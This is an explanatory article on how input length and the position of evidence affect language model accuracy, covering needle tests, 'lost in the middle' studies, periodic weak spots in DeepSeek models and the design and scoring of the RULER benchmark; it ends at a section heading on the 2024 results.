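# Whether shorter inputs improve language model performance, and what long-context benchmarks such as RULER show

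## How language models read long inputs and how the effect of length is tested

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Users can give the leading models several novels, or the code of a large program, and ask a question about the whole. But several experiments have found that models answer more accurately when given less text, even if the longer input contains everything in the shorter one.

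Those experiments raise the practical question of when a shorter input helps. Researchers compare models on long-context benchmarks such as RULER, a set of thirteen tasks whose length the tester can choose. The experiments also cast doubt on whether a good score on such a benchmark means that a model reliably uses information from far back in its input.

### Tokens, windows and attention

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, though the difference depends on the tokenizer. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for one of its models, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words on the company's current tokenizer and about 750,000 on its older one. The same book therefore takes about a third more tokens on the newer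 models.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both the input and the model's response. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model was trained on. Windows have grown fast. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) tested models including Llama 2, which had a window of 4,096 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had 128,000. The four latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* each have a window of a million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000.

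Input length is the number of tokens the user supplies, as distinct from the size of the model's context window. A model with a million-token window may get an input of 200 tokens or 900,000. Much of the performance loss researchers have measured begins at input lengths far below the window size, so the window size is a poor guide to the length at which performance starts to drop.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In "Lena buys rolls and eats them", for example, the token "them" would typically give a large weight to "rolls". The model repeats this process in each layer. The weights add up to a fixed total, so any added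 text takes some share of it, though a well-trained model can keep the share of irrelevant text very small. The number of token pairs to weigh also grows much faster than the text, from about half a million for an input of 1,000 tokens to about five billion for one of 100,000.

If a transformer weighed tokens by their content alone, it would treat "dog bites man" much like "man bites dog". Transformers therefore need position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands or how far apart two tokens are. Models learn to use this signal during training, mostly on texts much shorter than the context windows that developers now offer. To lengthen a window, developers often rescale the positions so that a long input fits into the range used in training. In its tests for *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma used this method to extend the windows of one model family, Alibaba's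 Qwen, from 32,768 tokens to 131,072.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes models' weaker performance on long inputs to an "attention budget" that every new token depletes, the relative rarity of long texts in training, and the loss of some precision when position encoding is stretched. It predicts a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure at some length. These explanations are plausible, but the article reports no experiment that separates their effects. Chroma tested 18 models and did not identify the mechanism either.

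### Kamradt's needle test

In November 2023, just after OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo with its context window of 128,000 tokens, the developer Greg Kamradt tested how well the model could find information in long inputs. His program, *Needle In A Haystack*, inserts an unrelated statement (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for it. It repeats the test with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths.

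The haystack consisted of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, according to the news site The Decoder. A second instance of GPT-4 graded the answers. Kamradt tried 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, from the top of the document to the bottom. He plotted the results on a grid with one cell for each combination.

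An early grid showed that GPT-4's recall got worse above 73,000 tokens. Kamradt noted in his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, that recall at large lengths was weak between 10% and 50% of the way down the document. Two weeks later he ran a finer grid, 35 lengths by 35 depths, on Anthropic's Claude 2.1, with haystacks of up to 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell progressively as the haystack grew.

Later models found the needle at almost every depth and length, and many people took that as proof that the models use their whole window. A model that finds the sentence anywhere in the input can reach every part of its window, and it is easy to conclude from this that long context is "largely solved", a belief Chroma describes as common. For some models, developers had published little other evidence. When Mai and Attia collected developers' published results on long inputs for *HELM Long Context*,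 they found only the needle test and one other benchmark for Amazon's Nova Pro, and nothing for Nova Premier, which has a million-token window.

A model could pass the needle test and still do badly at almost any other task involving a long document. The test asks for one fact, and the question shares its wording with the sentence that answers it, so an ordinary word search would do nearly as well. The answer, a piece of advice about sandwiches, also stands out among Graham's essays. The model doesn't have to combine facts, calculate anything, or tell the right sentence from similar ones. A perfect grid does show that the model can repeat a plainly stated fact from any part of its context window.

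### Four ways a longer input could lower accuracy

Here is an invented problem: "Lena buys 7 bags of 12 rolls and gives away 15 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 69. If we insert 30,000 tokens of essays between its two sentences, the first sentence is still there word for word. That sentence is the evidence, the part of the input that contains everything needed for the answer. If a model gets the short version right and the long version wrong, we need to explain why it failed on the long one.

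The model may have failed to find the evidence. For example, it replies that the text mentions no rolls, or it calculates with 17 bags. This is a failure of lookup, which means finding and repeating a stated piece of the input. Many papers use the term "retrieval" for lookup, which is easily confused with document retrieval, a search step outside the model that chooses which texts go into the input.

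Another possibility is that the essays contained something that misled the model. If one of them mentions a baker who sold 9 bags of rolls, the model may use the 9 and arrive at 93. Text that resembles the needed information but isn't the answer is called a distractor. An essay about start-up funding, by contrast, is merely irrelevant. The difference matters when designing an experiment, because a haystack full of distractors can be the same length as one made of unrelated prose.

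A third possibility is that the model finds the right numbers and ignores the irrelevant text, but reasons less before answering. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 24,180 tokens of reasoning for the problems alone and 11,876 with the passage in front, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. These averages don't establish that the shorter reasoning caused the extra errors, but they make it a serious possibility, which a needle test would never detect.

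Finally, length itself may do harm, even if the added tokens contain nothing distracting. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a problem sets x1 to 100, makes x2 equal to x1, and asks for x3, which is x2 plus 46. A model answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces added before the question, it correctly retrieved the value of x2 as 100, but a few lines later it concluded that it could not determine x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

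Researchers reach this last explanation by elimination, without identifying a mechanism. It can also overlap with the third, since length might impair performance partly by shortening the model's reasoning. Still, the four explanations call for different remedies. Better search within the input would fix failed lookups but would not help a model that stops reasoning too early. Removing near-misses would reduce distraction, but if length itself is the cause, the user also has to remove text that does not distract the model.

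### The matched comparison

The two versions of Lena's problem form a matched comparison because they contain the same question and evidence, one in a short input and the other in a long one. Both require the same arithmetic, so if a model does consistently worse on the long versions of many such problems, the added text is the cause.

Many long-context tests enlarge the task as they lengthen the input, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Suppose a test asks a model to total a list of purchases, first with 10 items and then with 1,000. If the model gets any single addition right 99.9% of the time, however long the input is, and its errors are independent, it will total the short list correctly about 99% of the time and the long list about 37% of the time. On a chart, this would look like a dramatic failure on long inputs, even though the drop comes entirely from the larger number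 of additions.

This confound is common. Chroma gives the example of Graphwalks, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model has to trace connections through a network described in the input. A longer input describes a larger network, which is harder to search. Such a benchmark may be a fair test of what people want from a model, since longer real documents often do contain more to connect, but it can't show whether the same task gets harder when more text surrounds it.

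Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, made the same complaint about earlier studies and set rules to avoid the problem. The relevant passages must stay the same at every length. The padding, which is text added only for length, must not contradict them or interfere with the reasoning. The experimenter must be able to control where each relevant passage appears. To keep models from taking shortcuts, each question should require combining several passages, and the facts should be new so that a model cannot answer from what it learned in training.

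Their dataset, FLenQA, follows these rules with 300 short true-or-false problems, 100 for each of three tasks. In one task, a model reads in one paragraph that Julie is younger than Julian and in another that Samantha is younger than Julie, then must judge whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Levy and colleagues expanded each problem to about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Average accuracy dropped from 0.92 to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, a small fraction of GPT-4's window. Half of the correct answers were "true" and half "false", so guessing would have scored 0.50, and the models had lost more than half of their advantage over it.

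The researchers also tried padding the input with only copies of the two key paragraphs, which left no irrelevant text to search through or be distracted by. Accuracy still fell in every model, though in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. This suggests that length itself does harm, although a page of repeated paragraphs is also an unusual input. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, passages from unrelated books mostly reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from other problems of the same task, which look much more like the evidence. Resemblance to the evidence alone therefore doesn't explain why the padding was harmful.

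Newer models have largely overcome this test. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on the 3,000-token questions of 82.0% for Phi-4, a small model without special training in reasoning, 90.8% for GPT-4o, 96.8% for o3-mini and 97.7% for Phi-4-reasoning. The last two scores are so close to 100% that 3,000 tokens of padding can no longer have much effect on models that reason before answering, at least on problems with two simple facts. Researchers need harder problems, as in the olympiad experiment, or far longer inputs to find an effect in such models.

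A matched comparison measures the total harm from the added text, but it can't show which of the four explanations is right. Chroma ran one with 306 questions about past conversations, giving the model each question once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) and once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Both versions required the same reasoning, but in the long one the model first had to find the relevant parts, sometimes among passages that only seemed relevant. Telling the explanations apart takes further controls. Du and colleagues asked models to recite the evidence word for word, to check whether they had found it, and replaced the essays with blank space to remove the distraction. Rodionov and colleagues counted reasoning tokens to see whether the model does less work.

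Even then the experimenter has to decide where the padding goes. Putting the essays in the middle of Lena's problem separates the evidence from the question by 30,000 tokens, while putting them in front keeps the two together without changing the input's length. If accuracy differs between these layouts, the difference is a position effect, meaning that it comes from where the evidence is rather than from the amount of text. Levy and colleagues tried the key paragraphs at the beginning, in the middle, at the end and scattered at random. Accuracy fell with length in all four arrangements, but it was often highest with the key paragraphs at the end, and some models did worst with them in the middle.

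## Where the answer stands in the input: "Lost in the Middle" and its later tests

In July 2023, four months before Kamradt's needle test, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that models do badly when the evidence is in the middle of the input, as Levy and colleagues also found later. Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the passage containing the answer step by step from the start of the input to the end. Accuracy was often high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered somewhat at the end, in a U-shaped curve. People still call the effect "lost in the middle", although the models in that paper are now outdated and later researchers have found curves of quite different shapes.

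### The 2023 experiments

The main task was to answer a question from a set of documents. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They gave the model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, totaling about 1,500, 2,900 or 4,400 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search program ranked most relevant. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the distractors included passages from the articles on Maria Goeppert Mayer and on Asian Americans in science and technology.

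To move the evidence, the researchers only changed the order of the passages, so the model got the same text every time. For reference, they also asked the questions with no documents, to see what each model remembered from its training, and with the answer passage alone. These are the percentages of correct answers with 20 documents:

| Model | No documents | Answer 1st | Answer 5th | Answer 10th | Answer 15th | Answer 20th | Answer passage alone |
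|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth, where it did slightly worse than with no documents. This may be partly because the instructions told the model to use only the documents, so it was not supposed to answer from memory if it overlooked the right one. None of the other models in the table fell below its score without documents. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct each varied by less than five points across all positions, and LongChat's score hardly recovered when the answer was at the end. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on 500 of the questions,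 scored higher than the others but still did worse when the answer was in the middle.

Extra documents lowered scores more when the answer was in the middle. When the answer was in the first document, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 76.9% with 10 documents and 73.4% with 30, a drop of 3.5 points. When the answer was near the middle, its score fell from 61.0% to 50.9%, a drop of about 10 points.

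Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped curve arises because models treat search results as ranked by relevance and favor the top ones. They shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random, which flattened the curve slightly but didn't remove the U shape. When they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose but was still lower with the answer in the middle, so confusion with similar passages can't be the whole cause.

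The paper's other task tested only lookup. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout, while GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the longest list, which was about 15,000 tokens. When the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) got every answer right. Since tokens draw only on earlier ones, a model that gets the question only at the end has to process all 300 pairs before it has any information about which one is needed.

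However, repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages. Perhaps seeing the question first is enough for a model to match an exact string, but not to judge which of 20 plausible passages answers it.

Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, an older type of model in which each input token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. On inputs no longer than those it was trained on, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst answer positions. On longer inputs, it did better when the answer was near the start or end than in the middle. The two larger Llama 2 models also did better at both ends, while the smallest did better only at the end.

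### Attention to both ends

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, examined attention weights to find out why models do worse when the answer is in the middle of the input. They gave the 20-document task to Vicuna, a small open model, and looked at the questions it got wrong when the answer passage was in tenth place. Its answers to these questions tended to resemble the first document, whatever that document was about. On average, documents near the beginning and end received more attention than those between them. This remained true after the researchers shuffled the documents, so the extra attention depended on position rather than content.

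Yet the model had not missed the right passage entirely. The tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer than when it didn't, but the difference was too small to make up for the advantage of the ends. Hsieh and colleagues therefore described attention as a sum:

attention to a document = its relevance + the bias of its position + noise

To measure the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and recorded how much attention it got. They then estimated a real document's relevance by subtracting the dummy's attention in the same position from the real document's attention. Suppose the first document gets 12 units of attention and the tenth gets 9, but the dummy gets 11 in first place and 5 in tenth. The corrected values are 1 and 4, so the tenth document is estimated to be more relevant.

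When Hsieh and colleagues ranked 20 documents by uncorrected attention, the answer passage was among the top three for 21% of the questions, compared with 15% if three were picked at random. After the correction, the figure was 68%. Applying the correction while the model wrote its answers improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. This is better evidence of a cause than the U-shaped weights are, since attention can correlate with a model's answers without determining them. But they tested the correction on only two models.

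*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weakness in the middle to training, which rarely teaches a model that any part of a long input may be crucial. The paper introduces training questions that each depend on one or more segments of about 128 tokens somewhere in an input of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A version of the small model Mistral-7B trained on these questions largely overcame the weakness. This explanation is compatible with the one based on attention bias, because the model may learn that bias in training.

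### How much of the window the input fills

Tests with much longer inputs often did not reproduce the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark separate from HELM Long Context, placed the needle at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the needle was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the results by measuring length as a share of the context window. An input of 4,000 tokens fills half of an 8,000-token window but only about 3% of a 128,000-token one. They tested six open models with windows in that range, using Levy and colleagues' three tasks and a fourth about people moving objects between boxes. They padded each problem to fill between 6% and 100% of the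 window and placed the evidence at the start, middle or end.

The U-shaped pattern was strongest in inputs that filled no more than half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for evidence at the start dropped to or below the accuracy for evidence in the middle, while accuracy for evidence at the end held up. In a nearly full window, models did better the closer the evidence was to the end.

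If the U disappears, that does not mean the model has improved. Veseli and colleagues add the gap between the start and middle scores to the gap between the end and middle scores, and they set the result to zero unless the middle score is lower than both. If a model scores 80% at the start, 60% in the middle and 80% at the end, the result is 40 points. If the score at the start falls to 55%, the result is zero, even though the model has only got worse.

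It is less certain that the U-shaped curve depends on the share of the window filled. Liu and colleagues' 20-document inputs filled about 72% of the window of the ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 18% of the 16K version's. By Veseli and colleagues' account, the U should have faded in the ordinary version. But the two curves are almost identical, with accuracies of 53.8% and 54.1% when the answer is in the tenth document. OpenAI may have offered much the same model with two different limits, in which case we can infer little from the advertised window about the length the model was built for.

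Veseli and colleagues also asked whether position affects the reasoning or only the lookup before it. For each problem, they added a lookup question about a fact stated in the text. If the problem was whether Samantha is younger than Julian, the lookup question might be whether Julie is younger than Julian. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82% of the problems when it answered the lookup question correctly and 38% when it didn't. Among problems with a correct lookup, position made much less difference, and for some models almost none. The researchers concluded that position affects reasoning largely because it affects lookup.

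This argument has a weakness. All the questions are true-or-false, and in the examples the paper prints, both questions in a pair have the same answer. A model that can't find the evidence and leans toward "true" would get both right or both wrong. That alone would make lookup and reasoning appear connected, and it could explain why a model scores below 50% on the reasoning questions after a failed lookup. The conclusion is plausible, but a test with open-ended questions would support it better.

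### Short evidence is harder to find

Most needle tests use a needle of one sentence. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of evidence and kept the same distractors, about 20,000 tokens of text on similar topics. For each question, they wrote a short document with just enough information to answer it, then longer versions with added supporting material. They tested seven models on questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics.

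Shorter evidence led to worse results on all three. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48% with the short documents and 73% with the longest, and GPT-4o went from 77% to 98%. Without distractors, the two models scored 96% and 98% with the short documents, so these contained enough information to answer the questions.

Position also mattered more when the evidence was short. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% with a short document at the start of the input and 33% with it near the end. With the longest version of the document, accuracy fell only from 84% to 65%. In both cases accuracy declined toward the end, without the recovery seen in a U-shaped curve. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models searching code for security flaws and calls it "lost in the end".

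The researchers suggest that longer evidence attracts more attention because it contains more relevant tokens. They also concede that longer evidence takes up a larger share of the input, which might itself matter. Repetition may also help. In their biomedical example, the short document gives the position of a genetic variant once, and the longest one gives it three times. Whatever the cause, the result is an exception to the idea that less text is better. The models did better with more text because the additional text was about the answer.

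### Whether the effect survives in newer models

All of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They call a claim expired if the line falls to a fifth or less of the original paper's effect by the end of September 2026.

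By this definition, 22 of the 50 claims have expired, 17 have weakened, 8 persist and 3 have become stronger. The expired claims include that models fail to count letters, invent references and have difficulty finding facts in the middle of long inputs, so the last of these is out of date as a general statement about current models.

But an expired claim can still be true of a particular model, as Queen and Zou point out. Suppose the original paper found a 20-point gap between the end and the middle of the input. If nine of ten new models have no gap and the tenth still has the 20-point gap, the average is 2 points, a tenth of the original. The claim has expired, but anyone who uses the tenth model has the same problem as in 2023. The trend also describes only the original kind of test, and a model that passes it may fail with longer inputs or harder tasks.

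*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a reasoning task at different points in a long input of filler text. For example, at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 96% with the task at the end and 8% with it in the middle. An average over positions would hide this gap. The paper also reviewed 11 long-context benchmarks and found that they commonly test the effect of position on lookup but rarely on reasoning. RULER does not report separate scores by position.

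The authors also tried leaving the task in the middle and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this raised accuracy to the level reached when the task was placed at the end, as expected if position were the problem. At 64,000 tokens the copy worked less well, so something besides position seems to matter at that length, though the experiment doesn't show what.

### Weak spots that recur every few tokens

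Position also matters at a much smaller scale in some current models, where moving the evidence by a single token can determine whether the model succeeds. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at ByteDance, found this effect in DeepSeek models in *Periodic Weak Spots*.

The cause has to do with how these models save memory. As a model processes a text, it stores a record of each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute everything for later tokens. This cache becomes very large with long inputs, so DeepSeek-V4 merges the records of neighboring tokens into summaries, starting a new group every four tokens. A token's place in this cycle depends on everything before it, so one additional character at the top of a document can change how the model groups all the text that follows.

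Zhu and colleagues first noticed the consequences when they asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to complete a line of code. The correct continuation was "8", and "32" was a plausible wong one. They put a decorative comment made of equals signs above the code and lengthened it one token at a time, leaving the code unchanged. The model preferred "8" for two lengths, then "32" for the next two, and continued to alternate this way.

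In a systematic test, they had models look up one of about 16,000 pairs in inputs of 128,000 tokens. They kept the requested pair near the middle and varied only its place in the cycle. Accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage points between the best and worst places. The gaps were largest in the base models, the versions before DeepSeek's final stages of training, and smaller but still large in the finished V4 models. The newer V4.1-Flash, where a group starts every two tokens, had the smallest gap.

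DeepSeek's models have other unusual features, so the researchers trained small models from scratch that were alike except for the merging. Every model that merged records had weak spots, with gaps of up to 78 points, and these recurred at the same interval as new groups. Without merging, the gaps were at most 6.1 points. One model with merging had almost the same average accuracy as its counterpart without it, but scored 9.9% at its worst place in the cycle, while the counterpart's lowest score was 58.4%.

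The model may fail when a group boundary separates the two halves of a pair, but this can explain only part of the pattern. In one small model with groups of eight tokens, only one of the eight positions splits a pair, yet accuracy varied by more than 50 points among the other seven.

Zhu and colleagues found another cause in how the model makes its summaries. It has to write them before it receives the question, as in Liu and colleagues' lookup task. Mixing eight tokens evenly would blur all of them. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers proved that each attention head, one of the parallel units that weigh tokens, does better to preserve one token and the next clearly and give up the rest. They also proved that training tends to make a head favor the same position in every group. Several heads may settle on the same position, which can leave other positions poorly covered.

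Results from the small models supported this. Some heads had learned to favor particular places, and switching off one of these heads mostly harmed lookup at the places it favored. When the researchers shifted the learned preferences by one to three places, the strong and weak spots largely moved with them. But models that simply averaged the tokens also had weak spots, even though they had no preferences to learn, so learned preferences can't be the only cause. For DeepSeek's own models, there is strong evidence that the weak spots follow the merging, but less complete evidence about what happens inside the models.

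An ordinary needle test would probably miss the problem. Kamradt's grid moves the needle by thousands of tokens at a time, so failures that recur every four tokens would look like random errors. Zhu and colleagues recommend shifting the whole input by a few tokens and asking the same question again.

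## RULER: how its thirteen tasks are built and scored

A needle test would measure only lookup, even if it were detailed enough to find DeepSeek's weak spots. In early 2024, developers commonly used needle tests and a few close variants to show that their models could handle long inputs, but they did not all run them the same way. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), written at the chip company NVIDIA, offered a broader benchmark that anyone could run. Its first author is not the Hsieh of *Found in the Middle*.

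Other benchmarks already had more varied tasks, such as summarizing documents or answering questions about them. But their texts had fixed lengths, in most cases averaging about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, so a tester could not set the same task at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of the material might also have been in the models' training data. RULER therefore uses a program to generate inputs of whatever length the tester chooses, mostly from made-up facts.

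The thirteen tasks belong to four families. The model looks for needles in eight tasks, follows a chain of variables in one, finds the most frequent words in two, and answers questions from a set of paragraphs in two.

### The needle tasks

RULER's needles pair a key with a value, as in "One of the special magic numbers for quiet-harbor is: 4821907." A notice at the top of the input warns the model that the text contains such numbers and that a quiz will follow. The question comes at the end, in this case what the magic number for quiet-harbor is. The eight tasks vary the haystack, the number of needles and how much the model has to return:

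| Task | Haystack | Needles | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, version 1 | Five short sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated | 1 | A seven-digit number |
| Single, version 2 | Paul Graham's essays | 1 | A seven-digit number |
| Single, version 3 | Paul Graham's essays | 1 | A 32-digit identifier |
| Multi-key, version 1 | Paul Graham's essays | 4 with different keys | The number for one key |
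| Multi-key, version 2 | None, since needles fill the input | As many as fit | The number for one key |
| Multi-key, version 3 | None, since needles fill the input | As many as fit | The identifier for one key |
| Multi-value | Paul Graham's essays | 4 with the same key | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Paul Graham's essays | 4 with different keys | All four numbers |

The second task is Kamradt's test with a different needle. In the multi-key tasks, the other needles are distractors that have the same wording as the right one and differ only in key and value. The multi-value and multi-query tasks test whether a model finds everything it needs, as it would have to if asked for every payment to a certain supplier in a company's records.

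In six of the eight tasks, the number of needles stays fixed and only the irrelevant text grows. This comes close to a matched comparison, although the program makes up new needles for each length instead of reusing the old ones. In the two tasks without a haystack, all the added text consists of further distractors, well over a thousand of them in the longest inputs. If a model does worse on those two tasks, the cause may be the length or the greater number of needles it can mistake for the right one.

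### Variable tracking

In the second family, the model has to follow a value from one variable to the next. For example, the input might contain "VAR A = 12345", then "VAR B = A" some pages later, and "VAR C = B" further on. The model must list every variable with the value 12345, which here means A, B and C. A search for the number would find only A. RULER uses a chain of five variables and makes the input longer only by adding filler between them.

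Hsieh and colleagues meant this task as a minimal substitute for tracking people and things in a text, where "Lena", "the baker" and "she" may all refer to the same person. But the standard version has only one chain, so a model could get full marks by listing every variable in the filler, without following any links. The program can add more chains to prevent this, and the researchers used such versions in their error analysis.

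### Common and frequent words

The two tasks in the third family stand in for summarizing, where the relevant information is spread over much of the input. In the first, the model gets a long numbered list of words and has to name the ten most common. Each of these ten appears 30 times, and each of the remaining words appears three times. To make the list longer, the program adds only uncommon words.

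A list of 900 entries would contain 300 for the ten common words and 600 for 200 uncommon ones. A list of 30,000 entries would still contain only 300 for the common words, with the other 29,700 going to 9,900 uncommon ones. The common words' share would drop from a third to 1%, even though each would still appear ten times as often as any uncommon word.

The other task uses a text of made-up words, and the model has to name the three most frequent. Their frequencies follow a steep curve, similar to that of words in ordinary language. In a text of N words, the word with rank k appears this many times:

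count = N / (ζ(α) × k^α)

α determines how steep the curve is, and the zeta function ζ(α) makes the counts add up to N. RULER sets α to 2, for which ζ(α) is about 1.645. In a text of 10,000 words, the five most frequent words then appear about 6,079, 1,520, 675, 380 and 243 times. The most frequent "word" is a row of dots that the model is told to ignore, so the right answer is the three words that appear about 1,520, 675 and 380 times.

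In a text ten times as long, all these counts would be ten times as high. The model would have more to count, but it could usually get the answer from a small part of the text. A lower α makes the task harder because it brings the counts closer together. The third correct word appears 56% more often than the next most common word when α is 2, but only 31% more often when α is 1.2.

### Questions with added paragraphs

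RULER's last family of tasks uses questions from two existing collections, SQuAD and HotpotQA, which come with the paragraphs that answer them. A SQuAD question needs only one paragraph, while a HotpotQA question requires combining information from more than one. RULER mixes these paragraphs with others drawn at random from the same collection. It lengthens the input by adding more random paragraphs, while the question and its evidence stay the same.

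The added paragraphs are random, so they are less likely to mislead a model than the distractors in Liu and colleagues' similar test. The tasks are still harder than finding a magic number, because the question may be worded quite differently from the paragraph that answers it. They are also the only RULER tasks about real facts, so a model may know some answers from training.

### Prompts and scoring

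Hsieh and colleagues began with 18 versions of the tasks and tried them on eight open models. They dropped five whose results closely tracked those of others in the same family. They kept tasks that most models did well on at 4K (about 4,000) tokens, to see whether models could maintain that performance on longer inputs. For each of the 13 remaining tasks, a program generates 500 examples at each of six lengths (4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K), for a total of 39,000 questions per model.

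Each prompt comes with an answer prefix, which is the beginning of a reply for the model to complete. The prefix is meant to keep models from refusing to answer or adding explanations. In the example above, it would be "The special magic number for quiet-harbor mentioned in the provided text is". For most open models, the researchers put the prefix at the start of the model's reply. For GPT-4, they put it at the end of the prompt, after an instruction to answer directly and without explanation.

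A program scores each reply by checking whether it contains the required text. If the answer has several parts, the score is recall, the share of those parts that appear in the reply. A model that returns three of four magic numbers gets 75%. Wrong additions don't lower the score, so a model that returns all four numbers and a wrong fifth one still gets 100%.

The prefix leaves a model no room to reason before it answers, so it is unsuitable for many current models. *LoongRL* (2025), which introduced a method for training models to reason about long inputs, therefore dropped the prefix when testing such models. It let them write up to 8,192 tokens and took the answer from the text after the reasoning. NVIDIA's *Long-context* documentation page now lists a separate mode without the prefix for chat and reasoning models, but the default still includes it. Two RULER scores are therefore comparable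 only if the testers handled the prefix the same way.

Automatic scoring can also make a formatting problem look like a lack of ability. During training, JetBrains's coding model Mellum 2 scored about zero on RULER's question-answering tasks at 128K but normally on the needle and word-counting tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model was continuing the prompt with more questions in the same style instead of answering. The developers chose not to add prompts like RULER's to the training data, because that would have raised the score without improving the underlying ability.

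### Effective length and weighted averages

A model's RULER score at a given length is the average of its scores on all thirteen tasks. GPT-4 scored 84.8% on the needle tasks at 128K, 99.6% on variable tracking, 79.7% on the two word-counting tasks and 59.0% on the two question-answering tasks. Its average was therefore:

(8 × 84.8 + 1 × 99.6 + 2 × 79.7 + 2 × 59.0) / 13 = 81.2

The needle tasks make up eight thirteenths of the total, so the score still depends mostly on lookup.

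Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest tested input at which its average score exceeds 85.6%. The threshold they chose is the score of the chat version of Llama 2 7B at 4K, the full size of its window. GPT-4 averaged 96.6%, 96.3%, 95.2% and 93.2% at the four shortest lengths, 87.0% at 64K and 81.2% at 128K, so its effective length was 64K, half of its window.

GPT-4 cleared the threshold at 64K by only 1.4 points. The threshold was 85.6%, but Llama 2's scores for the four families, which the paper gives in an appendix, average 87.2%. With that figure as the threshold, GPT-4's effective length would have been 32K. A problem like Mellum 2's could also keep a model below the threshold, since a model that scores zero on both question-answering tasks and perfectly on the other eleven averages only 84.6%.

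Effective length reduces six scores to a single cutoff, so the researchers also calculated two weighted averages. One gives the six lengths weights from 1 to 6, for users who mostly have long inputs. The other reverses the weights, for users who mostly have short ones. The weights add up to 21, so the results for GPT-4 are:

long inputs count more: (1 × 96.6 + 2 × 96.3 + 3 × 95.2 + 4 × 93.2 + 5 × 87.0 + 6 × 81.2) / 21 = 89.0

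short inputs count more: (6 × 96.6 + 5 × 96.3 + 4 × 95.2 + 3 × 93.2 + 2 × 87.0 + 1 × 81.2) / 21 = 94.1

The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B ranked fourth of 17 when short inputs counted more and ninth when long inputs counted more. The much smaller GLM4 9B ranked sixth under the first weighting and third under the second.

### The results in 2024

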